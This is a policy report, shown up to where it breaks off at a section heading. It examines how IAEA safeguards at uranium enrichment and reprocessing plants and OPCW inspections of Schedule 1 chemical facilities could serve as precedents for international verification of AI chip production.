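# Uranium enrichment plants and Schedule 1 chemical facilities as precedents for verifying AI chip production

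## Why compare AI chip plants with enrichment plants and nerve-agent laboratories?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send inspectors into civilian sites to check that governments are not making weapons there. The IAEA inspects reactors, fuel factories and uranium stores, and the OPCW inspects chemical plants and laboratories. In both fields, a small group of sites poses most of the danger. In the nuclear field, these are the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. In the chemical field, they are the facilities that make nerve agents and similar chemicals for research or defence.

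Some researchers now want international inspectors at the plants that make chips for advanced AI. Developers train the largest AI models on many thousands of specialised chips that only a few plants can make, so governments that wanted to check compliance with limits on AI could start there. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines whether nuclear inspection offers a workable model, and concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control has already managed. But it focuses on mechanisms built into the chips rather than on the plants that make them.

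A few-site regime is a verification system that puts most of its effort into a small number of declared, high-risk sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also visit many ordinary plants, so neither runs a pure few-site regime. But their experience at the most dangerous sites is the closest thing to a precedent for verifying chip plants.

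### The two treaties and their inspectors

The IAEA is the older body. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces it to US President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations. Governments founded the agency in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to control it. At first, its controls covered individual items that one country supplied to another, starting in 1959 with a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. The agency now has 181 member states and about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

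The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, made the IAEA's job much bigger. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each must sign an agreement that lets the IAEA check its nuclear material through inspections and other measures called safeguards. Carlson and colleagues point out that a state may still use nuclear material for non-explosive military purposes, such as powering a submarine.

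The treaty lets only five states, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, keep their nuclear weapons for now, though it obliges them to pursue disarmament. The IAEA applies safeguards in those five only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. On 30 June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements of all types in force with 191 states. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and makes it politically easier for them to follow up a suspicion about a secret site. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 137 states with both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol in force at the end of 2024.

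The IAEA has little power to punish. When its inspectors find a breach, the director general reports it to the agency's board of 35 countries, and the board reports it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to every party. None may develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and each must destroy any it already has. The OPCW, based in The Hague, verifies compliance with both obligations. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 193 parties, eight of which had declared chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023, which brought the verified total destroyed to about 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category. In 2024, 200 of the 229 inspections took place at industrial facilities.

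### Declarations and inspections

Both systems begin with a declaration, in which a state formally reports its sites, stocks and activities to the inspecting body. An inspection is a visit to check whether the declaration is true.

Iran shows what a nuclear declaration involves. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report to the agency's board, counts 22 declared nuclear facilities and one smaller location. For each, Iran must give the IAEA design information, accounts of the nuclear material, and access, so that inspectors can compare both the designs and the accounts with what they find in the building.

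Chemical inspectors also check a declaration rather than conduct a police-style search. When an OPCW team arrives at a plant, the operator briefs it for up to three hours, and the team then tours the production areas. It may examine records, interview staff and ask for samples. The OPCW's 2014 fact sheet *Three Types of Inspections* describes routine visits as "cooperative events".

Declarations contain many innocent mistakes, so a discrepancy is weak evidence of cheating. In 2024, because of incorrect declarations, OPCW teams travelled to three chemical plants that turned out not to qualify for inspection. States also report their trade in listed chemicals, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold.

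The more serious weakness is that a declaration can be correct but incomplete. By visiting every site on the list, inspectors can confirm that each entry is accurate, but not that the state listed every site. Baker found that an earlier version of nuclear safeguards, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In each case, outsiders discovered the weapon programme or the state gave it up before it produced a weapon.

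The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem with challenge inspections. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the other party has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can block the request. Yet no party had requested a challenge inspection by October 2014, according to the OPCW, and none did in 2024.

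### Why enrichment and reprocessing are the sensitive steps

Most of the nuclear fuel cycle handles material that is useless for a bomb in its existing form. Only about 0.7% of mined uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually to between 3% and 5% for a power reactor. A factory then makes the enriched uranium into fuel rods for a reactor, where some of the remaining uranium becomes plutonium. Plutonium also works in weapons, but at this stage it is mixed into intensely radioactive spent fuel. Some countries store the spent fuel, while others send it to a reprocessing plant, which dissolves it and separates out the plutonium and leftover uranium.

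How dangerous each material is depends largely on how much work remains to make a bomb from it. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA estimates the "conversion time" from each form to the finished metal parts of a bomb, assuming the state has already built its workshops, practised with substitute metals and tested the non-nuclear components. Plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal takes seven to ten days. Oxides and other pure compounds of the same materials take one to three weeks. Plutonium in spent fuel takes one to three months, and uranium below 20% enrichment takes three to twelve months.

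Enrichment and reprocessing produce material that can be turned into weapon components in days or weeks rather than months. A state that steals natural uranium or spent fuel still needs one of these two kinds of plant to make weapons material. The difference between civilian and military use is especially small for enrichment, because an operator can feed a centrifuge plant's low-enriched uranium back through the machines to raise it to weapons grade.

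### How much material, and how quickly

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's task is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. No one could plan an inspection until both phrases had numerical definitions.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). Because the uranium figure counts only uranium-235, a significant quantity is about 42 kg of total uranium at 60% enrichment and about 28 kg at 90%. These are planning figures that allow for manufacturing losses, and they differ from the critical mass, which is the minimum needed for a chain reaction.

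The timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity is missing. For highly enriched uranium it is one month, which the IAEA was still applying to Iran in 2025. The traditional goal is three months for spent fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. Longer periods are possible in states where the agency has concluded that no secret nuclear activity exists. These goals largely determine the inspectors' workload, since a store of highly enriched uranium needs checking roughly every month, while a store of low-enriched reactor fuel might need checking once a year.

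Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, thought both numbers too lax. Cochran used estimates that a state with modest skills could build a bomb of about Hiroshima's power from 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium, and that a skilled one could use half as much or less. Cochran proposed cutting the significant quantities for these materials by a factor of about eight. The one-month goal is too long because a state that already holds the metal could finish its bomb parts in ten days, well before a monthly inspection. Even prompt detection would leave diplomats too little time to stop the state, since the IAEA's staff must first report to the board and the board to the Security Council.

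The goals are still useful for planning, because inspectors use them to decide where to go and how often. No comparable figures exist for AI chips. Anyone designing an inspection system for chip plants would have to decide how many missing chips matter and how soon inspectors must notice the loss.

### Three schedules and thousands of ordinary plants

Almost every nuclear weapon programme must go through enrichment, a single difficult process, but chemical weapon programmes have no equivalent. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention instead sorted chemicals by danger and commercial use, using criteria that appear in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*.

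Schedule 1, the most restricted list, holds chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, along with closely related chemicals and the ingredients used in the last step of making them, provided they have little or no peaceful use. The convention allows their production only in small amounts and for a few purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them, and that industry may make in bulk.

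A broad class called "other chemical production facilities" sits below the schedules. Most of these plants make discrete organic chemicals, which the introduction for industry from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention describes as compounds of carbon other than its oxides, sulfides and metal carbonates. This definition covers a large part of the ordinary chemical industry. Inspectors visit because some of these plants have equipment that could make more dangerous chemicals.

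The OPCW's counts for the end of 2024 show how quickly the numbers grow as the danger falls:

| Class | Example | Facilities declared | Facilities open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 28 | 28 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 457 | 229 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | 400 | 374 |
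| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making common organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 |

Schedule 1 facilities make up about half a percent of the sites that OPCW inspectors may visit. The schedules guide inspection but do not define what counts as a chemical weapon. Chlorine is not on any schedule, but a state that fills a shell with it still breaks the convention. An inspectorate that concentrates on a short list of sites depends on the list being based on the right things to watch.

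### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip begins as a blank silicon wafer in a logic fab, a semiconductor fabrication plant that makes processors. Over several months, machines repeatedly deposit thin films on the wafer, print circuit patterns with light and etch away unwanted material, until the wafer holds dozens of large processor dies, the rectangles that workers later cut apart. The Taiwanese company TSMC does this for most of the leading designs. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce high-bandwidth memory in their own fabs, stacking thin memory dies and wiring them together vertically so that data can move in and out very fast. An advanced packaging plant then mounts the processors and memory side by side on a base layer with extremely fine wiring, and seals and tests the result. The AI chip is complete only after this step, when it can be installed in a server.

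An inspector could in principle count wafers at the logic fab, memory stacks at the memory fab or finished chips at the packaging plant.

### The idea to test

The main argument for a regime that covers only a few sites is that inspectors can spend more time at each one. Suppose an agency can afford 2,000 inspector-days a year, where an inspector-day is one inspector working for one day. That allows 100 days at each of 20 sites, enough to get to know the plant and its staff, but less than half a day at each of 5,000 sites. If a dangerous capability depends on a few sites, inspectors can watch them all closely at a modest total cost.

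Closer inspection of declared plants makes cheating there riskier but does nothing directly about undeclared plants, so it gives a determined government more reason to build a secret one. Inspection still helps, because a secret plant takes money and time to build, and foreign intelligence agencies might find it. How much it helps depends on how big the secret plant has to be.

A secret uranium enrichment plant can be small. Cochran, drawing on work by the physicist Marvin Miller, described a centrifuge plant that could produce 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year on about 500 square metres of floor, using less than 100 kilowatts of power. It would leak almost nothing into the air. If the state could feed it low-enriched uranium from a declared plant, it could be smaller still. A leading-edge chip fab is an enormous building full of specialised machines from a handful of suppliers, so chips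 might suit a regime that monitors only a few sites better than uranium does. But a state might not need a leading-edge fab, and packaging chips takes far less space than making the dies.

Three measures make the nuclear, chemical and chip cases comparable. Inspection intensity is the effort inspectors put into each site, measured mainly in inspector-days per year, along with how often they visit and how much notice they give. Cost covers the agency's spending and the operator's burden, including lost production and the risk that inspectors learn trade secrets. Evasion risk is the chance that a state could violate the treaty without timely detection, at a declared or hidden site. Agencies can count inspector-days and publish budgets, but they have to infer evasion risk from detected cases, which exclude any state that cheated successfully.

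## How do inspectors check an enrichment plant without learning its secrets?

The owner of an enrichment plant wants inspectors to confirm that the plant makes only reactor fuel, but does not want them to learn how its centrifuges work. A competitor could use that knowledge to cut costs, and a government could use it to build a secret plant. Inspections would put chip makers in a similar position, because they also guard their production methods.

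A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas to raise the share of uranium-235 slightly, and a plant passes the gas through many connected centrifuges. The uranium hexafluoride arrives and leaves in large steel cylinders. Operators call the incoming uranium "feed," the enriched uranium "product," and the leftover depleted uranium "tails."

### Three ways to misuse a declared plant

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for plant designers, describes three kinds of misuse. An operator could divert declared uranium by removing some of it and hiding the loss in the accounts. It could bring in uranium that the IAEA does not know about (undeclared feed), enrich it to the plant's usual level and take it away. Or it could enrich uranium above the declared level, perhaps far enough for a weapon.

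| Misuse | Why the operator's accounts may not reveal it | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting declared uranium | The operator could report false weights or enrichments | Weighing and sampling cylinders, seals, an annual inventory |
| Running undeclared feed | None of this uranium appears in the accounts | Daily declarations with surprise visits, cameras and flow monitors where cylinders connect to the plant |
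| Enriching above the declared level | The operator would leave the more enriched uranium out of its reports | Unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls, swipe samples, enrichment monitors |

The deadlines also differ, because the one-month goal applies only when the misuse produces highly enriched uranium. For natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives the goal as detecting the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 within a year. One full product cylinder of 5% enriched uranium contains roughly that amount.

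Inspectors can look for missing uranium without going near a centrifuge, because they can weigh and sample the cylinders in the storage yard. But to rule out higher enrichment, they need information from inside the plant, and governments argued for years about how much they should get.

### The dispute over the centrifuge halls

Urenco, a partnership between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, started its first two plants in the Dutch town of Almelo in 1972. The treaty that governs the partnership requires "appropriate safeguards procedures" at all its facilities, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). Governments and inspectors still had to agree on what those procedures would be.

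For more than a decade, inspectors found no way to check an enrichment plant without learning its secrets. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), which draws on documents released by the US, British and German governments, found that the main obstacle was inspectors' access to sensitive areas. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors at the Almelo enrichment plant said they wanted to go in and were told they could not. Staying outside was "fine", the official says, but it gave no assurance that the operator was not diverting uranium or enriching it further.

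West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States over whether inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty should look for undeclared material and activities. If inspectors only had to check what a state had reported, they had much less reason to enter the centrifuge halls.

In November 1980, the countries with centrifuge technology began a joint study called the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The six were Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia. The IAEA and the inspectorate of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, also took part.

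*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), one of the project's working papers, compared ways to inspect a centrifuge plant that the United States was planning in Ohio. It narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, locations and working methods to ten candidate strategies. Inspectors who carried their own instruments into the halls would need to enter between once a week and once a month. If they installed permanent monitors there, they might need to enter only once a quarter or once a year. Other strategies put instruments on the roof or in the outer walls, so that inspectors would rarely or never go in.

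None of the ten avoided the basic conflict. Frequent access to the floor of the hall would provide most of the useful safeguards information but also expose the most technology. Gordon and colleagues considered having a plant employee carry a camera to places in the hall agreed with the inspectors. They rejected this as impracticable because the operator would control the camera and could misrepresent its location.

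The three Urenco governments struggled to agree even among themselves. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal with the inspectors on the rules for Almelo. Walker concludes that the partnership probably slowed the talks, but thinks that its role in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, together with the limited access agreed in the project, did more good than a separate Dutch deal would have.

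### The bargain

After two and a half years, the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the centrifuge halls. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reported that the participants concluded this was the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants in states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The operators let inspectors into their most sensitive rooms, and in return the inspectors accepted few visits and limits on what they could do there. The participants never resolved their disagreement about undeclared activities, but they did not need to, because they could all accept the same list of practical measures.

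Inspectors make 4 to 12 of these visits a year at plants with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, according to *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014), a set of teaching slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory. (Separative work measures enrichment effort, and 1,000 tonnes a year would supply about seven or eight large reactors.) Durst and colleagues put the range at 4 to 14. The operator must let the inspectors in within two hours of their request, which gives staff time to find escorts and cover sensitive equipment, but probably not to dismantle illicit pipes and remove the uranium.

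Inside, the inspectors look for unreported equipment that could add or remove uranium and for changes in the connections between groups of centrifuges. They compare what they see with reference photographs. They may also hold a radiation detector against a pipe to check the enrichment of the gas inside, and wipe surfaces to collect traces of uranium.

Inspectors get less access in practice than the written rules allow. The IAEA's criteria provide for taking gas samples inside the hall, but Durst and colleagues found that operators and governments seldom allowed it, so inspectors took samples elsewhere or relied on swipes. Some countries also refused unannounced visits at night, at weekends or on holidays.

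### Checking the building

Unannounced visits are one part of a system that begins before the plant is built. A state with a full safeguards agreement must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors may visit every month or every quarter during construction, while they can still see pipes that floors and walls will later hide. They take photographs, compare the building with the plans and look for features that the plans leave out.

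Inspectors aim to learn every route by which uranium could enter or leave. An extra valve might be innocent, but it might also let an operator withdraw gas that never passes the official measuring points. The IAEA guide therefore recommends few openings, visible pipes, and access panels with alarms wherever pipes must run through closed spaces. Durst and colleagues suggest labelling or colour-coding the pipes so inspectors can follow each one from end to end.

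Once the plant is running, the IAEA re-examines the design information at least once a year. At newer plants, it has used a laser scanner to make a three-dimensional record of the equipment. A scan can reveal a small change that a person would miss, but it is so detailed that the record needs protection.

### Weighing and sampling the uranium

To detect diversion, inspectors compare what enters the plant with what leaves. The total uranium must balance, and so must the uranium-235, since enrichment moves uranium-235 from one stream to another but does not create or destroy it.

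Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium in a year, at 0.711% uranium-235. It makes product at 4.5% and tails at 0.25%, and its stock inside the pipes does not change. Two equations describe the year:

- Total uranium: 1,000 = product + tails
- Uranium-235: 1,000 × 0.711% = product × 4.5% + tails × 0.25%

The plant should therefore produce about 108 tonnes of product and 892 tonnes of tails. Of the 7,110 kg of uranium-235 that went in, about 4,880 kg should be in the product and 2,230 kg in the tails. If the cylinders hold noticeably less, the inspectors need an explanation.

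Inspectors have difficulty measuring the uranium accurately enough. A 1% error in the same direction on every measurement would amount to 71 kg of uranium-235, almost as much as the 75 kg whose diversion they are trying to detect. According to Boyer, instruments that measure enrichment through the cylinder wall have an uncertainty of 5% to 25%. Laboratory analysis of a sample reduces this to between 0.1% and 0.5%, but takes longer and interferes more with the plant's work.

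Inspectors take quick measurements of many cylinders and slower laboratory samples from a few. The quick measurements can detect an empty cylinder that should be full, while the laboratory samples can detect whether an operator has removed a little uranium from each of many cylinders. Inspectors often weigh cylinders on the operator's scales, which are more accurate than portable equipment. They test the scales with a standard weight that they keep under seal at the plant.

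The IAEA wants to be able to check every shipment in and out, and aims to check a random sample of at least 20% of the flow. A 20% sample would have a 20% chance of including a single falsified cylinder, but about an 89% chance of including at least one if there were ten. Random checks therefore work best against large or repeated diversions.

Once a year, inspectors verify all the uranium they can reach. At a large plant, this can take ten inspectors five working days. Stopping the centrifuges would be expensive, so the plant keeps running while staff swap the cylinders connected to it for ones that inspectors have already checked. Traditionally, inspectors also came every month to check the uranium that had moved since the previous visit.

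### Seals and cameras

After measuring a full cylinder, inspectors attach a metal or electronic seal that shows whether anyone has opened the cylinder since. An intact seal preserves what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, so inspectors can save time by relying on the old measurement instead of repeating it at every visit. If the seal is broken, they have to measure again.

Most of this work involves tails, because a plant may store thousands of cylinders of tails for years. Inspectors replace hundreds of seals at a single plant during the annual inventory, and the IAEA has proposed sealing cylinders in groups to save time. IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals across all types of nuclear site in 2021.

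Cameras can record activity at the stations where staff connect cylinders to the plant. They are especially useful during the annual inventory, when an operator might move a cylinder that inspectors have already counted and present it to be counted again. But in 2009, operators and governments generally did not allow cameras inside the centrifuge halls. That limited the IAEA's view of the halls between visits and made other ways of detecting enrichment more important.

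### Swipe samples

The IAEA has taken environmental samples at enrichment plants since 1996. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory, which looks for tiny particles of uranium and measures their enrichment. If a plant has declared a maximum of 5% and the cloth holds particles enriched to 60%, the operator has to explain the discrepancy.

Swipes suit a secretive industry because inspectors can take them without opening a machine or reading a control panel. Particles can also stay on a surface after the misuse has ended, so inspectors who arrive too late to see the illicit equipment may still find evidence of it.

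The method has limits. A few particles do not show how much uranium the plant enriched, and equipment or people from another site may have carried them in. Boyer warns inspectors to avoid contamination and to learn a site's history before they interpret a result. Swipes also would not expose undeclared feed enriched only to the usual level, because its particles would look like those from declared production.

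### Monitors that work between visits

A permanent monitor on a pipe could check enrichment every day without an inspector in the room, but engineers took decades to develop good ones. *The development and experience of safeguards* (1987) described an established inspection routine at the Dutch and German Urenco plants. Researchers still had no satisfactory way to measure enrichment inside the centrifuge halls, however. The operators would have welcomed any fast, reliable way to confirm that enrichment was low, but experts disagreed about whether one was possible.

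The IAEA later approved a portable instrument for inspectors and a fixed one that stays attached to a pipe. The fixed one was designed to detect only whether the gas was highly enriched, which is enough to raise an alarm without inspectors learning much about how well the plant performs. It did not suit every plant, and by 2019 Urenco had removed it from its British site at Capenhurst and was waiting for a replacement.

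A newer device, the online enrichment monitor, gives an actual enrichment figure. According to *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016), one sensor measures radiation from the uranium-235 in the pipe, while others measure pressure and temperature, which are used to calculate the total uranium in the gas. Dividing the amount of uranium-235 by this total gives the enrichment. The IAEA began using the device in 2016, including in Iran as part of the extra monitoring agreed in 2015.

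An enrichment reading alone does not show how much uranium is passing through. Inspectors could measure that with load cells, electronic scales under the cylinders where they connect to the plant. With both kinds of data, the IAEA could calculate the plant's uranium balance almost continuously rather than once a month. *Safeguard Analysis of Material Flows in a Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant* (Cleary, Carchon and van der Meer) tested continuous weighing against two diversions in a computer simulation and found that it detected both. Nobody had yet tested the system in practice.

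Goldston and colleagues consider load cells a weak point because the operator shares control of them. They recommend developing a flow meter that the IAEA could keep under its own seal. They also point out that monitors on the pipes cannot show what is happening in a section that the operator has shut down for maintenance, so someone may still have to inspect it in person.

### Daily declarations and surprise visits

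The Hexapartite approach focused on highly enriched uranium and did less to address undeclared feed. An operator could bring in an unreported cylinder after one monthly inspection and remove it before the next. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, judged that the IAEA needed to strengthen its methods to have an adequate chance of detecting this.

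The solution was a "mailbox", which inspectors had already used at fuel factories. Each day, the operator records the plant's status in a secure computer, including which cylinders have arrived, are in use or are ready to leave. The operator cannot change an entry afterwards and must keep the listed cylinders at the plant for an agreed period. Inspectors arrive at short notice on a random day and compare the entries with what they find.

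This works because the operator has to submit each declaration before knowing whether anyone will check it. If a cylinder connected to the plant is missing from that day's list, the operator cannot add it when inspectors arrive. The operator also keeps every declared cylinder long enough for inspectors to select it, so they can check declarations from several previous days in one visit.

The method can also save effort. Durst and colleagues describe plants where inspectors made three to six short-notice visits a year instead of monthly ones, in addition to the annual inventory. The IAEA guide states that mailboxes with random inspections can achieve the same level of verification with fewer inspection days.

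### How likely is a random visit to catch misuse?

Suppose an operator misuses a plant for 30 days and inspectors visit the centrifuge hall at random times during the year. The chance that any one visit falls within those 30 days is 30/365, or about 8%. The chance that it misses is therefore about 92%. For *n* independent visits, the chance that at least one catches the misuse is:

1 − (1 − 30/365)^*n*

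The chance is 29% with four visits a year and 64% with 12. Each extra visit adds less than the one before, and reaching 90% would take 27 visits, more than double the upper end of Boyer's range.

The result depends heavily on how long the misuse lasts. With 12 visits, the chance is 88% if the misuse lasts 60 days but only 21% if it lasts seven. The shorter period matters because, according to Goldston and colleagues, the operator of a large modern plant could perhaps rearrange it and make a first significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium within days.

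The formula also assumes that an inspector who arrives during the misuse is certain to notice it. If the inspector has only an even chance of noticing, the chance that 12 visits detect 30 days of misuse falls from 64% to 40%. A plant could lower the chance of detection by hiding too much behind covers, without refusing a visit.

Another assumption is that the operator cannot predict the next visit from the last one. Twelve visits at regular monthly intervals would leave almost no 30-day gap, but the operator could plan around the dates. Choosing one random day in each calendar month would only partly solve this, because an operator visited on the 2nd would know the rest of the month was free. Independent random timing removes that advantage but leaves some long gaps by chance.

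Swipe samples improve the odds by extending the period in which a visit can find evidence. If particles remained detectable for six months after the 30 days of misuse, and inspectors always found them, even four visits a year would have a 97% chance of detecting the misuse. But inspectors might not find the particles until months after the uranium had left the plant. That would help prove a violation, but it would be too late to meet the one-month goal.

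Monitors make a bigger difference because they operate every day, so detection does not depend on a visit falling in the right month. If a monitor has a 90% chance of detecting the misuse, and its failures are unrelated to the timing of visits, adding it to four random visits would raise the chance of detection from 29% to about 93%. Inspectors could also go to the hall in response to an alarm, so fewer of their visits would depend on luck.

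False alarms could undo much of that benefit. Goldston and colleagues describe a large plant with 24 enrichment monitors and suggest that each could report every six hours, which makes about 35,000 reports a year. If one report in a thousand were a false alarm, there would be 35 false alarms a year, far more than the number of unannounced visits the operators agreed to. Inspectors would either frustrate the operator by following up on every alarm or start to ignore them.

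### How the rules protect the operator's secrets

Operators had two objections to letting inspectors in. One was commercial, since the design and performance of their centrifuges affect what they can charge for enrichment. The other was that inspectors might take centrifuge know-how home to governments that wanted nuclear weapons. That know-how did spread, through a network that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran from Pakistan, but Khan had gained access to it in the 1970s while working for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, not as an inspector.

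The most important protection is a limit on what inspectors need to know. They have to know where the pipes go, how the groups of centrifuges connect and how enriched the gas is. Durst and colleagues state explicitly in their advice to designers that inspectors do not need to see inside a centrifuge. Each centrifuge's casing hides its most sensitive parts, so an inspector can walk past thousands of them without learning how to build one.

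Planning the visit also helps protect secrets. The IAEA guide recommends specifying which tasks in the hall inspectors do themselves, which activities they may watch and what the operator may hide. A plant can set a fixed inspection route that gives a clear view of the pipes but not of the sensitive equipment. The plant may hang a curtain over something only when keeping inspectors away from it would not protect the secret well enough.

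Inspectors need the reference photographs and some detailed drawings, but these stay at the plant in a locked container with two seals, one from the IAEA and one from the national authorities. Neither side can open it without the other finding out, which assures the operator that nobody has copied the drawings and the IAEA that nobody has altered them.

A state that has accepted an additional protocol can also ask for "managed access" when inspectors want to visit other parts of the site. It must declare in advance which places need protection and why. It cannot use secrecy to stop inspectors from reaching a credible conclusion, and if it refuses sampling at one location, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question. If an operator hides so much that inspectors cannot do their work, the case may go to the IAEA's board.

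Continuous monitors create a newer problem, because a detailed record of flow and enrichment could reveal how efficiently a plant runs. Inspectors could review the data at the plant with the operator's staff present. Goldston and colleagues suggest that each instrument send only two bits out of the plant every six hours. One would show whether the instrument was working, and the other whether the plant looked normal or a person needed to check. Cameras could work the same way, with software that reports a change in the pipes without releasing the picture.

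Reliable monitors could also benefit operators, who might be able to ship finished cylinders without waiting for an inspector and so keep less enriched uranium at the plant.

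## Why can constant inspection of one reprocessing plant still leave material unaccounted for?

Inspectors at an enrichment plant can weigh a steel cylinder of uranium and put a seal on it. At a reprocessing plant, much of the plutonium is in acid solution, moving through pipes and tanks behind thick concrete walls, where the radiation is too strong for anyone to enter.

Remote-controlled machines chop the spent fuel rods into short pieces and drop them into hot acid. The acid dissolves the fuel but leaves the rods' metal casing behind as short tubes called hulls. The solution flows to an accountancy tank, where staff measure its plutonium for the first time. Solvents then separate the plutonium from the uranium and the waste, and the plant turns the purified solution into powder.

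### The material balance

Inspectors check the plutonium with a material balance, which works like a shop's annual stocktake. For each period, usually a year:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel and sends out 7,900 kg in product and waste. It should have 400 kg left. If staff clean out the equipment, measure everything and find 360 kg, then 40 kg is unaccounted for, which is five significant quantities.

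The operator draws up the material balance, and the IAEA independently checks at least some of the figures for falsification. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) lists the possible causes of a gap in it: plutonium stuck in the equipment, waste that is hard to measure, poor estimates, incompetence, theft by staff and diversion by the state. Until someone finds the cause, inspectors cannot rule out theft or diversion. An immediate alarm may well be false, but if they wait for an explanation, they may miss the one-month detection goal, which applies to both separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

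### Why the balance never closes exactly

A reactor's operator calculates the amount of plutonium in a spent fuel rod from the fuel's history. The first direct measurement takes place at the reprocessing plant's accountancy tank, where staff multiply the volume of liquid by the concentration of plutonium in a small sample. The volume gauge may be slightly off, the liquid may not be evenly mixed, and the laboratory's analysis has its own error.

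Some plutonium never reaches the product, because it stays in the hulls, in sludge or in liquid waste. Instruments that measure it from outside the container work well on pure material but badly on contaminated scrap. At Tokai, a Japanese nuclear site where researchers had made plutonium fuel for decades, press reports in the mid-1990s put the plutonium in scrap at 100 to 150 kg. For the most contaminated scrap, measurements were uncertain by 10% to 50%, against an international standard of 4%. (Chip fabs have a similar accounting gap, in the wafers and dies that they scrap.)

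Plutonium also sticks to the equipment, and this residue is called "hold-up". A French plant at Cadarache that made reactor fuel from plutonium closed in 2004. Its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handled it. While dismantling the gloveboxes in 2009, workers recovered 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg.

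Repeating a measurement removes only some of these errors. Suppose a plant measures its plutonium in 400 batches a year, each with an independent 1% error. The errors would mostly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 0.05% in the yearly total. But if the tank's gauge always reads 1% high, the yearly total will also be 1% too high.

### What a 1% error means at a large plant

The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% in a reprocessing plant's material balance. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, found that this figure had not changed between 1990 and 2001, and took that as a sign that measurement had improved little.

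Shirley Johnson, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards project for Japan's Rokkasho plant, set out the standard example in 2009. The plant can process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of that, or 8,000 kg, is plutonium, so a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) reports that Japan's power companies expect 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. A 1% error would then be 66 kg, still about eight significant quantities.

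More inspectors would not shrink this error, because it comes from gauges, samples and pipes. Concentrating reprocessing at one large plant makes the error at that plant larger. Cochran estimated that a state could divert a significant quantity undetected from a large reprocessing plant in about a month, but would need about a year at a plant a tenth of the size.

### Miller's calculation

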